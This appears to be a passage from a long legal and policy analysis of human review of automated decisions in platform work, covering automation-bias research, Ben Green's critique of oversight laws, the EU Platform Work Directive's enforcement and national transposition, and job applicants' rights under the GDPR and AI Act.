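Competence probably helps most where an error is hard to recognise, as the emissions experiment suggests, but competent people can still rely too much on automated recommendations. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance to automation bias. Kaya and Bogers describe research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI, which he called "falling asleep at the wheel".

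Training is more popular than the evidence for it warrants. A 2010 research review found that automation bias persisted even after people were trained and told to verify the machine's output. In the American hiring experiment, some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations and is often used in diversity training. They were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Teaching reviewers about specific errors, such as those in location data, seems more promising than warning them about bias in general, though these studies did not compare the two.

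Authority to override recommendations can make decisions worse as well as better. The professionals in Italy and Germany overrode the fair AI in favour of applicants they preferred. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues of 15 service companies, in which managers who more often made exceptions to a job test's recommendations hired worse workers on average. This was a correlation, and these managers may have had harder jobs to fill, but it is a good reason to check overrides as well as approvals.

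The four conditions do not reduce reviewers' caseload, which depends on how many staff the platform hires. They also let the platform decide what reviewers see on the screen, which may matter as much as who the reviewers are.

### Green's critique of human oversight

A rule that relies on people to correct software could do harm if they often fail to do so. Ben Green argued this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), which a law journal published in 2022. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. He used "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular decision, so his critique applies more to the directive's human decision rule than to the evaluation it requires every two years.

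Green argued that most research shows people cannot reliably do what human oversight policies expect of them. They defer to bad recommendations, override good ones and often trust an algorithm more when it comes with an explanation, even a wrong one. He therefore concluded that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can buy an algorithm that it would not trust on its own, point to the human reviewer as a safeguard and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

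He did not want to leave decisions to algorithms. He proposed that an agency first justify in writing why it needs an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned human checks work. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification.

Some later evidence supports Green. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's own summary of its experiment, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. In the Jobindex data, however, recruiters made a biased list fairer, and Green cited a study of child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms effectively therefore seems too strong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that oversight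 works to the extent that errors are detectable, overseers can identify them and the available interventions are effective, all of which a platform can influence.

Another reply is that human review has benefits besides accuracy, because an employee can listen to the courier's side and has to answer for the decision. Green accepted that ethical and contextual judgments need humans. But this reply holds only if somebody does listen, which Article 10(5) does not guarantee.

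His argument is also weaker where the realistic alternative to flawed human review is worse. A government agency might decide not to buy an algorithm if it could not rely on human checks, but a delivery platform already has the software, and without Article 10(5) it could in some cases let the software suspend people by itself. Even an inattentive employee stops a few wrong suspensions, though her approval could make the rest look legitimate to couriers and courts.

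The directive's rules on evaluation, impact assessment and consultation partly answer this concern. But Green considered it essential to have evidence that human review works before a platform starts relying on it, and the rules do not require that.

### Designs that improve correction

The best-studied remedy for over-reliance on automated recommendations is to make people decide before they see the recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 experiments that this reduced over-reliance, but *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes that people prefer and trust designs that don't require it. A platform that chooses the design its staff like best may therefore choose one that makes them more likely to over-rely on the recommendations.

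If the queue contains only files that the software flagged, an employee knows each one was flagged even when the score is hidden. The platform would have to mix in some unflagged files. Checking 100 flagged files at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, and adding 100 unflagged ones doubles that. Adding only ten would take less time, but the employee would know that almost every file had been flagged. The unflagged files can also reveal fraud that the software missed.

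A related approach, letting people search for themselves, produced the highest ratio at Jobindex. Giving recruiters more information can also help. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments in which some shortlists drew on reports from AI-led interviews as well as CVs. Candidates from those shortlists passed a later interview more often, by 17.5 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in the other. The interviewers did not know how candidates had been selected. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8 points, and two of the authors are affiliated with micro1, an AI recruitment company. The experiments tested whether recruiters chose better candidates, not whether they caught the AI's mistakes.

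Explanations are less reliable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people accept the AI's recommendations more often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. An explanation such as "unusual delivery pattern" gives an employee nothing to check, while a map showing the courier's position and the customer's address for each suspicious order lets her test the claim in seconds.

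Overriding the software should also take no more work than agreeing with it. If a platform wants written reasons, it should ask for them in both cases. If only overrides require them, the extra typing may discourage corrections, as it did in the emissions experiment.

Another common suggestion is to add a second reviewer, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes in a list of questions for employers who have to comply with the AI Act. Two people who see the same fraud score can make the same mistake, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. The second reviewer therefore adds more if she sees neither the score nor her colleague's decision.

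The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A platform could give its staff test files with known answers, but it would have to count both the false alarms they miss and the fraudsters they clear. Suppose 20 of 100 test files contain a false alarm and 80 contain real fraud. One employee rejects 15 of the false alarms and clears 4 fraudsters, so she gets 91 files right. Another rejects all 20 false alarms but clears 40 fraudsters, so she gets 60 right. If the platform counted only the false alarms they caught, the second employee would look better.

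## Enforcement and the state of national law

A platform that lets software suspend couriers, or that never checks what its reviewers do, may have to answer to a data protection authority, a labour inspectorate or a court. These bodies can impose very different fines, and a courier seeking compensation will normally have to go to court.

### Data protection and labour authorities

Article 24 of the directive makes the authorities that enforce the GDPR also responsible for Articles 7 to 11, "as far as data-protection matters are concerned". Those articles include the rules on human oversight, human decisions and human review. The maximum fine is the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 4% limit applies only to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

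Labour authorities and courts handle the rest, such as employment status, unpaid wages and dismissals. Each government sets its own penalties for these matters, but the penalties must be effective, dissuasive, and proportionate to the breach and the number of workers affected.

If software suspends a courier's account, a data protection authority can investigate the automated decision while a labour court decides whether the platform owes her wages. Article 24 of the Directive requires data protection and labour authorities to cooperate and exchange relevant information, including what they learn in inspections.

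The directive does not define what counts as a data-protection matter. A platform would have only a weak argument that closing an account is a contractual dispute outside the data protection authority's jurisdiction, because the legislators could extend the human decision rule to self-employed couriers only by treating it as a protection of personal data. The dismissal of an overseer for rejecting too many of the software's suggestions is harder to classify. It looks like a labour dispute, although the rule that protects the overseer is in Article 10, as is the human decision rule.

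If a platform operates in several countries, the data protection authority in the country of its main EU establishment normally leads the case under the GDPR. Such cases can take years. French drivers complained about Uber in 2020, and the Dutch authority fined the company for automated suspensions in August 2026. It is also unclear which country's rules the lead authority would apply if an Italian courier complained about a platform based in a country that has not transposed the directive.

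### Claims, evidence and retaliation

Fines go to the state, so a courier who has lost three weeks' income needs her own claim to recover it. Article 18 requires member states to give her a quick and impartial way to settle the dispute and a right to compensation for her loss. The article also covers people whose contract has ended, which is essential for anyone challenging a termination.

Few couriers will sue over €1,800, so Article 19 requires governments to let representatives, and organisations with a legitimate interest in defending platform workers, take part in court and administrative proceedings. They can act for one courier or several. If the same faulty fraud rule cost 50 couriers €1,800 each, a union could pursue €90,000 in one case, provided national procedure allows it to combine the claims.

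A union may also be better placed than an individual worker to challenge a pattern of decisions. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a case brought by trade unions, in which a court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced couriers' access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. An individual courier would have seen only that she could no longer book good shifts.

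The evidence is usually on the platform's servers. Under Article 21, courts and competent authorities can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence during proceedings. For confidential information, such as the thresholds in fraud software, the directive guarantees this power only for courts, which must have effective ways to protect the information. A labour inspector may therefore have less access than a judge, unless national law gives inspectors more. A courier can use Article 21 only after starting proceedings, so she may have to decide whether to sue without knowing how strong her case is.

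Articles 22 and 23 protect people who complain. If a platform terminates a courier's contract a week after she asked for a review, she can demand duly substantiated reasons in writing. If she then shows a court facts that suggest retaliation, and the timing might be enough, the platform has to prove it had another reason. Governments need not shift the burden of proof in proceedings where the court itself investigates the facts.

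Subtler retaliation is harder to prove. If the platform reopens a worker's account but her orders fall from 60 a week to 20, Article 22 prohibits this if her complaint was the cause. But Article 23 shifts the burden of proof to the platform only for terminations and actions with equivalent effect. Unless a court accepts that losing two-thirds of her orders is equivalent, she has to prove that her complaint caused the drop, and her best chance is to ask the court to order the platform to disclose its assignment records.

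### What inspectors found at Foodinho

The Italian data protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian delivery company, under the GDPR. The decisions show that an inspection can uncover much that a courier cannot see on her phone.

In July 2021, the authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million. It found that the company had not properly told its couriers how its order-assignment system worked and had not ensured that the results of its scoring were accurate and fair. Couriers also had no procedure for obtaining human intervention or contesting an automated decision, even though such decisions could exclude some of them from work. Inspectors found that the company recorded couriers' locations every 15 seconds and collected the battery level of their phones.

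Foodinho appealed, and a Milan court annulled the fine as excessive. In September 2023, Italy's highest court overturned that judgment and sent the case back to Milan. The dispute was about the size of the fine, so it hardly weakens the findings about human intervention.

The second fine, of €5 million, came in November 2024 after the inquiry into the deactivation of Sebastian Galassi's account. The authority found that the app had sent couriers' personal data, including their location, to other companies without telling the couriers, even when they were not working. It also found that Foodinho had used facial recognition unlawfully, and it banned further processing of this biometric data. It ordered the company to rewrite the messages it sent when it blocked or deactivated an account.

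The authority again found that Foodinho lacked the safeguards the GDPR requires for automated decisions, this time in the scores that gave some couriers priority in booking shifts and in the assignment of orders. The first fine had evidently not made the company add them. The second fine was about €140 for each of the more than 35,000 couriers affected, none of whom received any of it.

Labour and social security cases can involve far larger sums. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million in contributions and fines from Glovo for treating couriers as self-employed. However, the authorities can win such a case without examining how the software makes decisions, so the case may not change the company's review procedures.

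### Which countries met the deadline

Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had transposed the directive by 2 December 2026. Haász (2026) named these four in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, based on the EUobserver survey in which Stawiska counted four. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli had named only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia.

These counts come from journalists and researchers. Governments must also send the Commission the texts of their main measures, which EUR-Lex lists, but notification does not prove that a national law implements the directive fully or correctly. The Commission still has to check that, and the Court of Justice has the final say.

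Haász reports that three other countries, Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic, had implemented parts of the directive, and that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving people who work through platforms an employment status. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. The employment law firm Littler adds that Spain introduced a presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium did so in 2023. Such a presumption may make it easier for a courier to prove that she is an employee, but it does not give her a contact person or a written reply within two weeks.

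The late countries include France and Germany, the EU's two largest. France was still drafting its law, and its labour minister had said it would miss the deadline. Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Governments had had two years, with support from the Commission through an expert group and workshops, as The Brussels Times reported.

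According to Stawiska, unions also warn that some governments plan to use the new laws to weaken existing labour law. Under Article 26, the directive is not a valid ground for reducing the general level of protection that platform workers already have, but a government could still claim a different reason for the change.

### Italy's law

Italy's Legislative Decree 208/2026 entered into force on 2 December, according to Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo* (2026). The draft the government sent to parliament on 31 July, printed in Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2026), shows how it planned to apply the human review rules. Parliamentary committees and the data protection authority had not yet given their opinions on the draft, so details of the final decree may differ.

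Much of the draft copies the directive, but it is stricter about decisions made by software. A decision covered by the human decision rule is void unless a human being takes it, a consequence the directive does not specify. A courier suspended by software could therefore argue that the suspension was never valid, and claim the earnings she lost before an employee looked at her file.

The draft lists limiting, suspending and ending the *contractual relationship*, but mentions only closing the *account*. The same article of the draft doubles the fine if a breach led to the suspension of an account, which undermines the inference a platform might draw that software can still suspend an account for a few hours. NT+ Lavoro's *Su accesso e continuità del rapporto non può decidere l'algoritmo* also reports that a person must decide on measures limiting or closing an account.

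The draft strengthens several other rules:

- representatives of the self-employed take part in the two-yearly evaluation, which the directive does not require;
- the platform must send the results to representatives within 30 days;
- the contact person also handles the review of a decision, where the conditions for one are met, and does not merely discuss it;
- a courier can claim compensation for further damage even after the platform has corrected its decision.

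The last of these largely rebuts the platform's argument that once it has reopened a courier's account, it owes her nothing for the days she was locked out.

Elsewhere the draft is narrower than the directive. Article 11 requires a platform to correct any unlawful decision that software took *or supported*. The Italian draft applies this duty, and its deadline of 14 days from the adoption of the decision, only to decisions "taken by the automated system". A human must take every decision to suspend a courier, so a platform could argue that it never has to correct a suspension decided by a human, however wrong it was. This is probably a drafting mistake, and an Italian court should read the words in the light of the directive. If the final decree keeps this wording, amending it would be better than leaving couriers to argue the point in court.

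The draft also treats platforms whose software counts as high-risk under the AI Act as meeting the Italian rules on competent overseers if they have taken the human oversight measures in Article 14 of that act. This saves work because platforms can use one set of procedures for both laws. But Article 14 is mostly about designing a system so that people can oversee it, while the directive requires a platform to employ enough people to do so. A platform with a well-designed dashboard and one overworked employee might satisfy the AI Act but should not satisfy the directive. The provision does not affect the evaluation required every two years or the human decision rule.

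Under the draft, the national labour inspectorate imposes the fines. Breaking the human decision rule carries a fine of €3,000 to €10,000, which doubles if the breach led to a suspension or termination. It nearly always will, so the realistic range is €6,000 to €20,000. If inspectors fined a platform separately for each of 100 automated suspensions, it would owe between €600,000 and €2 million. But the draft refers to the adoption of "decisions" in the plural, and it does not set this fine per worker, as it does the fine for failing to answer requests for review. A platform would argue that 100 suspensions are one breach, and a single fine of €20,000 would hardly deter a large company.

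The data protection authority can still impose GDPR fines for unlawful processing of personal data, and the maximum is at least a thousand times higher than for the labour inspectorate's fines. Platforms will probably fear the authority more. But it has many other companies to supervise, so frequent, smaller fines from inspectors could be more useful than a large one every few years.

### Estonia's dispute over one word

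In Estonia, the delivery company Wolt objected to draft legislation that required "continuous" human oversight of automated systems. *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped*, published by the Estonian trade union confederation (EAKL), reports that Wolt took "continuous" to mean uninterrupted and proposed "regular" oversight at defined intervals instead.

Wolt's objection to the word "continuous" was fair if it meant that somebody must watch a screen at every moment. The directive does not require that, but it does require oversight between the two-yearly evaluations. If a law allowed oversight once every six months, staff could miss a faulty update that locked out hundreds of couriers in a weekend. A better compromise would be to require alerts for unusual results, such as a sudden rise in suspensions, and to make an employee responsible for responding to them.

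### The Czech bill

The Czech government's draft Platform Work Act is expected to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, August 2026). Under the draft, which follows the directive closely, only a human may decide to restrict or terminate a contract or cancel an account, and someone with the authority to override automated decisions must supervise the systems.

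The bill also sets a deadline for compensation, which the directive does not. According to Szabová, if a decision "is found" to infringe a courier's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or compensate her within two months. If the two weeks start only when the infringement is found, the bill avoids the risk that the deadline expires before the courier has asked for a review, but it could also keep her locked out for longer than the directive allows.

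| | Directive | Italian draft, July 2026 | Czech bill, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect if software alone terminates a contract | Left to national law | Decision is void | Not permitted |
| Reply to a request for review | Two weeks | 14 days | Two weeks |
| Correction of an unlawful decision | Two weeks from the decision | 14 days from the decision, if the system took it | Two weeks |
| Compensation | If correction is impossible | Also in addition to correction | Within two months, if not corrected |
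| Fines outside data protection law | Left to national law | €6,000 to €20,000 for most breaches of the human decision rule | CZK 200,000 to 3 million (about €8,000 to €125,000) |

The Czech authorities may also ban a platform from operating after a serious violation. For data protection breaches, the bill uses the GDPR's limits on fines, so the maximum is about 160 times the highest ordinary fine. As in Italy, this gives a platform a strong incentive to argue that its breach is purely a labour matter.

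### Germany and the question of subcontractors

Germany's labour ministry had published no draft bill by late September and was still examining what to do about subcontractors, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). On 25 September the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, passed a non-binding resolution asking the government to present a bill soon. It also called for platforms to employ food and grocery couriers directly.

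In November, *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supported a ban on subcontracted labour in food delivery. Such a ban would also make human review simpler, because a courier employed directly by the platform would at least know whom to ask. A subcontracted courier may have a contract with a small company while the platform's software assigns her orders and flags her for fraud. The subcontractor cannot explain her score because it has never seen it, and the platform may tell her to speak to her employer. The directive requires the same level of protection for her as for a courier with a direct contract, but national law must specify who answers her questions.

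A ban could take longer to agree than a simple transposition of the directive. Germany could first pass a law making the platform responsible for explaining and reviewing decisions its software supported, whoever employs the courier, and then decide whether to require direct employment.

### What happens to late governments

The Commission can take governments to the Court of Justice, starting with a letter of formal notice. On 25 September it sent such letters over several other overdue directives and gave governments two months to respond. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reports that 18 countries received letters about electricity market rules alone, so missing a deadline is not unusual.

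The Court can impose fines. Simet and Bacciarelli cite fines of €34 million for Germany's delay in protecting whistle-blowers, and €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day for Spain's delay with a directive on work-life balance. The German fine came in 2025, more than three years after the deadline. The prospect of a fine may persuade governments to act sooner, but it doesn't help couriers who lose their accounts in the meantime.

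### A courier without a national law

If a platform suspends a courier in Berlin on 10 December 2026, she cannot sue it directly under Article 10(5), because a directive is addressed to member states and does not by itself impose duties on a private company.

The Court of Justice confirmed in 1994 that Paola Faccini Dori could not invoke an EU directive against a private company, even though Italy had failed to transpose it in time. She had signed up for an English correspondence course at Milan's central station and then changed her mind, and the directive gave consumers a right to cancel such contracts. The Court added that Italian courts had to interpret national law in the light of the directive as far as possible, and that the state might have to compensate her if that was not enough.

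The duty to interpret national law this way could help the courier in Berlin if the law she relies on leaves room for interpretation. For example, if a company may end a contract only for a good reason, or must exercise its rights in good faith, a judge can take into account that no human examined her case. But a judge cannot contradict the clear wording of a statute or impose a fine that national law does not provide for.

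The GDPR still applies in full in a country that has no national law implementing the directive. A suspended platform worker there can ask for her data, complain to a data protection authority free of charge and claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR. If software alone suspended her, Article 22 of the GDPR may be almost as useful as the directive. She loses more if an employee approved the suspension after a quick look at her score, because Article 22 may then not apply, and without a national law she has no right under the directive to written reasons, a contact person or a reply within two weeks.

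She could also sue the German state. Under the Court's case law, the state is liable if the directive is intended to give individuals rights whose content is clear from its text, the state's breach is sufficiently serious, and the breach caused her loss. The human decision rule and the right to a review seem clear enough, and the Court has held that failing to take any measures by the deadline is a serious breach in itself.

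The main difficulty for a worker suing the state is proving causation. If software alone locked her out, the government can reply that the GDPR already prohibited this and that she should sue the platform. If an employee was involved, she has to show that a proper review would have reopened her account sooner. For example, if the platform ignored her photograph of a closed road for six weeks, then reinstated her the day it looked at it, she could argue that a right to a reply within two weeks would have put her back at work a month earlier. At €600 a week, that month is worth about €2,400. A lawsuit against the state could easily cost more, so a union would probably have to bring the first one.

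## What job applicants can claim under current EU law

The couriers and drivers in these cases all had platform accounts they could lose. People whose applications a platform rejects have far fewer rights.

For example, a woman applies to deliver food through an app in a country whose law follows the directive closely. She uploads her identity card, takes a selfie, says which evenings she is free and records a short video about herself. Software scores her application, and two minutes later the platform emails her to say it cannot offer her an account.

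### What the directive gives platform applicants

Article 2 of the EU Platform Work Directive lists recruitment as a significant decision, so software that scores an applicant to a delivery platform is an automated decision-making system. Two provisions protect the applicant even if she has never made a delivery.

Under Article 7(2) of the Platform Work Directive, the limits on processing personal data apply "from the start of the recruitment or selection procedure". A platform may not use software to judge from an applicant's video whether she seems anxious, to infer her ethnic origin from her name or to predict whether she would join a strike. Article 7 also bans identifying someone by searching a biometric database, so the platform may not compare her selfie with stored photos of every courier it has removed, even to catch people who sign up again under a new name. It may compare the selfie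 with the photo on her own identity card, if the GDPR allows it.

One of these limits, which is poorly suited to applicants, bars a platform's automated systems from collecting data about a person who is "not offering or performing platform work". An applicant has not performed any, but the sensible reading is that she offers her work by applying. A very literal reading might otherwise stop the platform from even processing her application form.

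Article 9(5) requires the platform to tell her about the automated systems it uses in the selection procedure before that procedure starts, so the information belongs on the sign-up page. Like the notice for couriers, it has to cover the main parameters and their relative importance. She might learn that availability on weekend evenings counts most, followed by distance from the city centre. That could help her guess why the platform rejected her, but the notice describes the system in general, not her own result. Unlike a courier, she can't ask for a more detailed version.

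The platform's impact assessment under Article 8 also has to cover its hiring software. However, the platform only has to seek the views of people who already work through it and their representatives, not rejected applicants.

### Why a rejected applicant probably gets no review

The human decision rule in Article 10(5) and the right to a review in Article 11 protect a "person performing platform work". Under Article 2, that means someone who works under a contract with the platform or an intermediary. A rejected applicant has neither worked nor signed a contract. Article 9(5), by contrast, refers to "persons undergoing a recruitment or selection procedure", so the legislators had a separate term for applicants and did not use it in Articles 10 and 11.

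The term "persons performing platform work" in the Platform Work Directive can also plausibly be read to include applicants. Article 7(2) protects "all persons performing platform work" from the start of selection, which suggests that the term covers people once they apply. The definition of an automated decision-making system supports the same reading, because it treats recruitment as a decision affecting "persons performing platform work", even though a rejected applicant does not yet perform any. If the term includes applicants, Article 11 would entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation, a contact person and a reply within two weeks.

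A court would probably not go that far. Even without this reading, the word "recruitment" in the definition has a purpose, because it brings hiring software under Articles 7, 8 and 9(5). Article 7(2) does extend the term "persons performing platform work" to applicants, since protecting only those who later get the job would make no sense. But it does so expressly and only for "this Article", and Articles 10 and 11 have no similar paragraph.

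Even if the opposite reading prevailed, the human decision rule would be hard to apply to job applicants. Rejecting an applicant restricts, suspends or terminates nothing, so she would have to argue that never getting an account is as harmful as losing one. That may be true for someone who needs the income, but the rule seems to assume an existing relationship.

A courier who already rides for one platform and applies to a second is literally a person performing platform work. The second platform would argue that Article 11 gives her rights only against the platform she works through. It would probably win, because otherwise an experienced courier could demand a review of a rejection while a newcomer with the same score could not.

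Someone who has signed a contract but not started work has a stronger case. If software blocks her account before her first shift, she has not yet performed any work. But the block limits her ability to work through the account, which is how recital 46 defines a restriction, and a court should probably protect her. A platform can avoid this by running all its checks before it offers a contract. Whether a background check needs a human decision could therefore depend on whether the app runs it before or after the contract is accepted.

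The applicant also has weaker means of enforcing her rights, because the right to redress in Article 18 and the protection against retaliation in Articles 22 and 23 cover only people who perform platform work. She can still complain to the data protection authority, which enforces Articles 7 and 9 using its GDPR powers. To challenge the rejection itself, she has to rely on the same general laws as an applicant to any other employer.

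### When an ordinary employer rejects people automatically

An insurance company hiring a claims handler is not a digital labour platform, so the directive does not apply to its applicants. Their main protection is Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

Job applicants rarely have to argue about whether a decision's effect was significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR, because recital 71 gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of decisions the article covers. The parties can more easily dispute this when a platform worker's account is briefly locked. The article applies regardless of the technology, so it covers a simple rule that rejects everyone without a certain diploma as well as a language model that reads CVs.

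If 1,000 people apply and software rejects 700 of them without anyone reviewing their applications, the insurer needs one of the three exceptions. It will rarely find a law that authorises automated rejection, and applicants can hardly consent more freely than couriers can. That leaves the exception for decisions necessary for entering into a contract.

In their guidelines on Article 22, the European data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. At two minutes each, 40,000 applications would take one recruiter about 33 weeks. The insurer's 1,000 would take about 33 hours, so its claim that it had to automate looks much weaker.

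If the exception applies, a rejected applicant can ask for human intervention, and the insurer normally has a month to respond. Article 22 does not require the insurer to keep the vacancy open, so her application may be reviewed after someone else has started the job.

### A ranking followed by a brief look

Many employers would instead use software to rank applicants. If the insurer did this, its software would rank all 1,000, and a recruiter would open the first 30 files and invite eight people to an interview. The other 992 would get the same rejection email.

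A human clearly decided to reject 22 of the people whose files she read. The other 970 have a good argument that software alone rejected them, since nobody opened their files and their rank determined the outcome. The Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling supports them, because it treated a score as a decision in itself where the recipient draws strongly on it. The insurer could reply that a person chose to stop after 30 files, but the software determined which 30 she read.

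If the recruiter scrolled through the remaining names for 20 minutes, she would spend just over a second on each person, which would hardly help. If she opened 100 lower-ranked files and moved some of those applicants up, she would have exercised judgment about those 100, but the other 870 would still have an arguable claim.

Applicants are unlikely to know that they have a claim. An employer that regards its decision as human will not explain the logic of its software, because the GDPR guarantees that explanation only for solely automated decisions. An applicant can still ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include her score. If she learns that she ranked 640th, she can complain to the data protection authority, which can ask the employer how many applicants' files its staff opened.

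Compensation is harder to get because the applicant has to prove damage. An applicant with 999 competitors can rarely show that a careful reader would have hired her. Distress is easier to prove than lost wages but brings less compensation. In 2025, the Court of Justice held that feelings such as annoyance can count as damage under the GDPR if the person proves them. The claimant had applied for a job at a bank, which sent a message about his pay to the wrong person.

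EU equality law also covers recruitment, for both employees and the self-employed, whether a person or software made the decision. The main difficulty for applicants is getting evidence. Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer, applied twice for a job at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview or reasons. In 2012, the Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, or on what criteria. But it added that a national court may take an employer's refusal to give any information into account when deciding whether the facts suggest discrimination. If they do, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. An employer that refuses to disclose anything about its ranking software therefore takes some risk, but the applicant has to go to court to benefit.

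### The AI Act's rules for hiring systems

The AI Act could fill part of this gap. It classes AI systems as high-risk if companies use them to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, including for self-employed work. It would therefore cover both the insurer and the delivery platform. Systems that only do a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a standard format, can be exempt from the high-risk classification. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, including those that rank candidates by predicted performance. The act does not cover simple filters that only execute rules written by people.

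Article 14 mainly addresses the company that develops the software, which must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Warnings did little for participants in the experiments, so this requirement may achieve less than a screen that shows the relevant parts of an application next to the score.

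The employer's duties are in Article 26. It has to:

- follow the developer's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them;
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

Neither article requires a human to make the decision. The insurer could let the software reject 700 people while one well-trained overseer watched the rejection rates, without necessarily breaking the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR would still restrict these automated rejections.

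Article 86 would help the people ranked below 30th. If an applicant considers that a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she has a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the employer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human was involved, so the recruiter's involvement would not exempt the insurer. But the article sets no deadline, and it does not require the employer to appoint a contact person or reconsider the rejection.

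Applicants will have to wait for most of this. The duties for high-risk hiring systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Legislators separated this amendment from the planned GDPR changes because the August deadline was so close (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June (Heuking, *AI Omnibus 2026*, 2026). The delay also affects the applicant's right to know that an employer uses such a system, for which negotiators agreed a fixed starting date (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, 2026).

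It is less clear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies yet. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 14 and 26, so an applicant might argue that it has applied since August 2026. The employer would answer that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying systems are among those postponed. The employer's argument seems stronger, because a right to an explanation is of little use while employers have no duty to understand or record what their systems do.

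Some applicants may wait even longer, because Article 111 of the AI Act exempts systems already on the market when the duties start to apply. The exemption ends when a system's design changes significantly. Hiring software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for most products, but employers and developers could argue about which updates are significant.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as their voice or face, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban also covers recruitment. Therefore, neither the insurer nor the delivery platform may score a video interview for enthusiasm.

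### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, but the proposal is not law. National governments adopted their position in October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The Parliament has not yet agreed on its own position.

The article currently sets out a right with exceptions. The Commission's text would instead list the conditions under which companies may take solely automated decisions, a change that EDRi (2026) criticised. It would also apply the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means", which matters more for hiring.

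That phrase would undermine the best argument against the insurer, which is that one recruiter could have read all the applications in a week. It might also allow an employer to claim that every rejection is necessary for entering into a contract, however few people applied, because it always has to choose among applicants before it can hire one. A court might resist that reading, because "necessary" would no longer limit anything in recruitment. A recital in the proposal would still require the company to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but it does not mention human methods.

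*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to four past disputes. They concluded that, under those rules, Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even if a human could have made the decisions. An employer could make the same argument about automated CV screening.

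Governments preferred a milder version. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, proposed to keep the prohibition and its limited exceptions, and to state in a recital that a company need not show that only software could take the decision. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft from May, again worded the rule as a right and made the exception depend on whether the automated *processing* is necessary. If the final law follows these drafts, the insurer would have to justify its use of software, but the fact that a human could have made the decision would not by itself defeat that justification.

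Under either version, applicants would keep the right to human intervention when an employer relies on the contract exception to let software reject them. The main effect on hiring would be that more applicants get human review only after a rejection and only if they ask for it.

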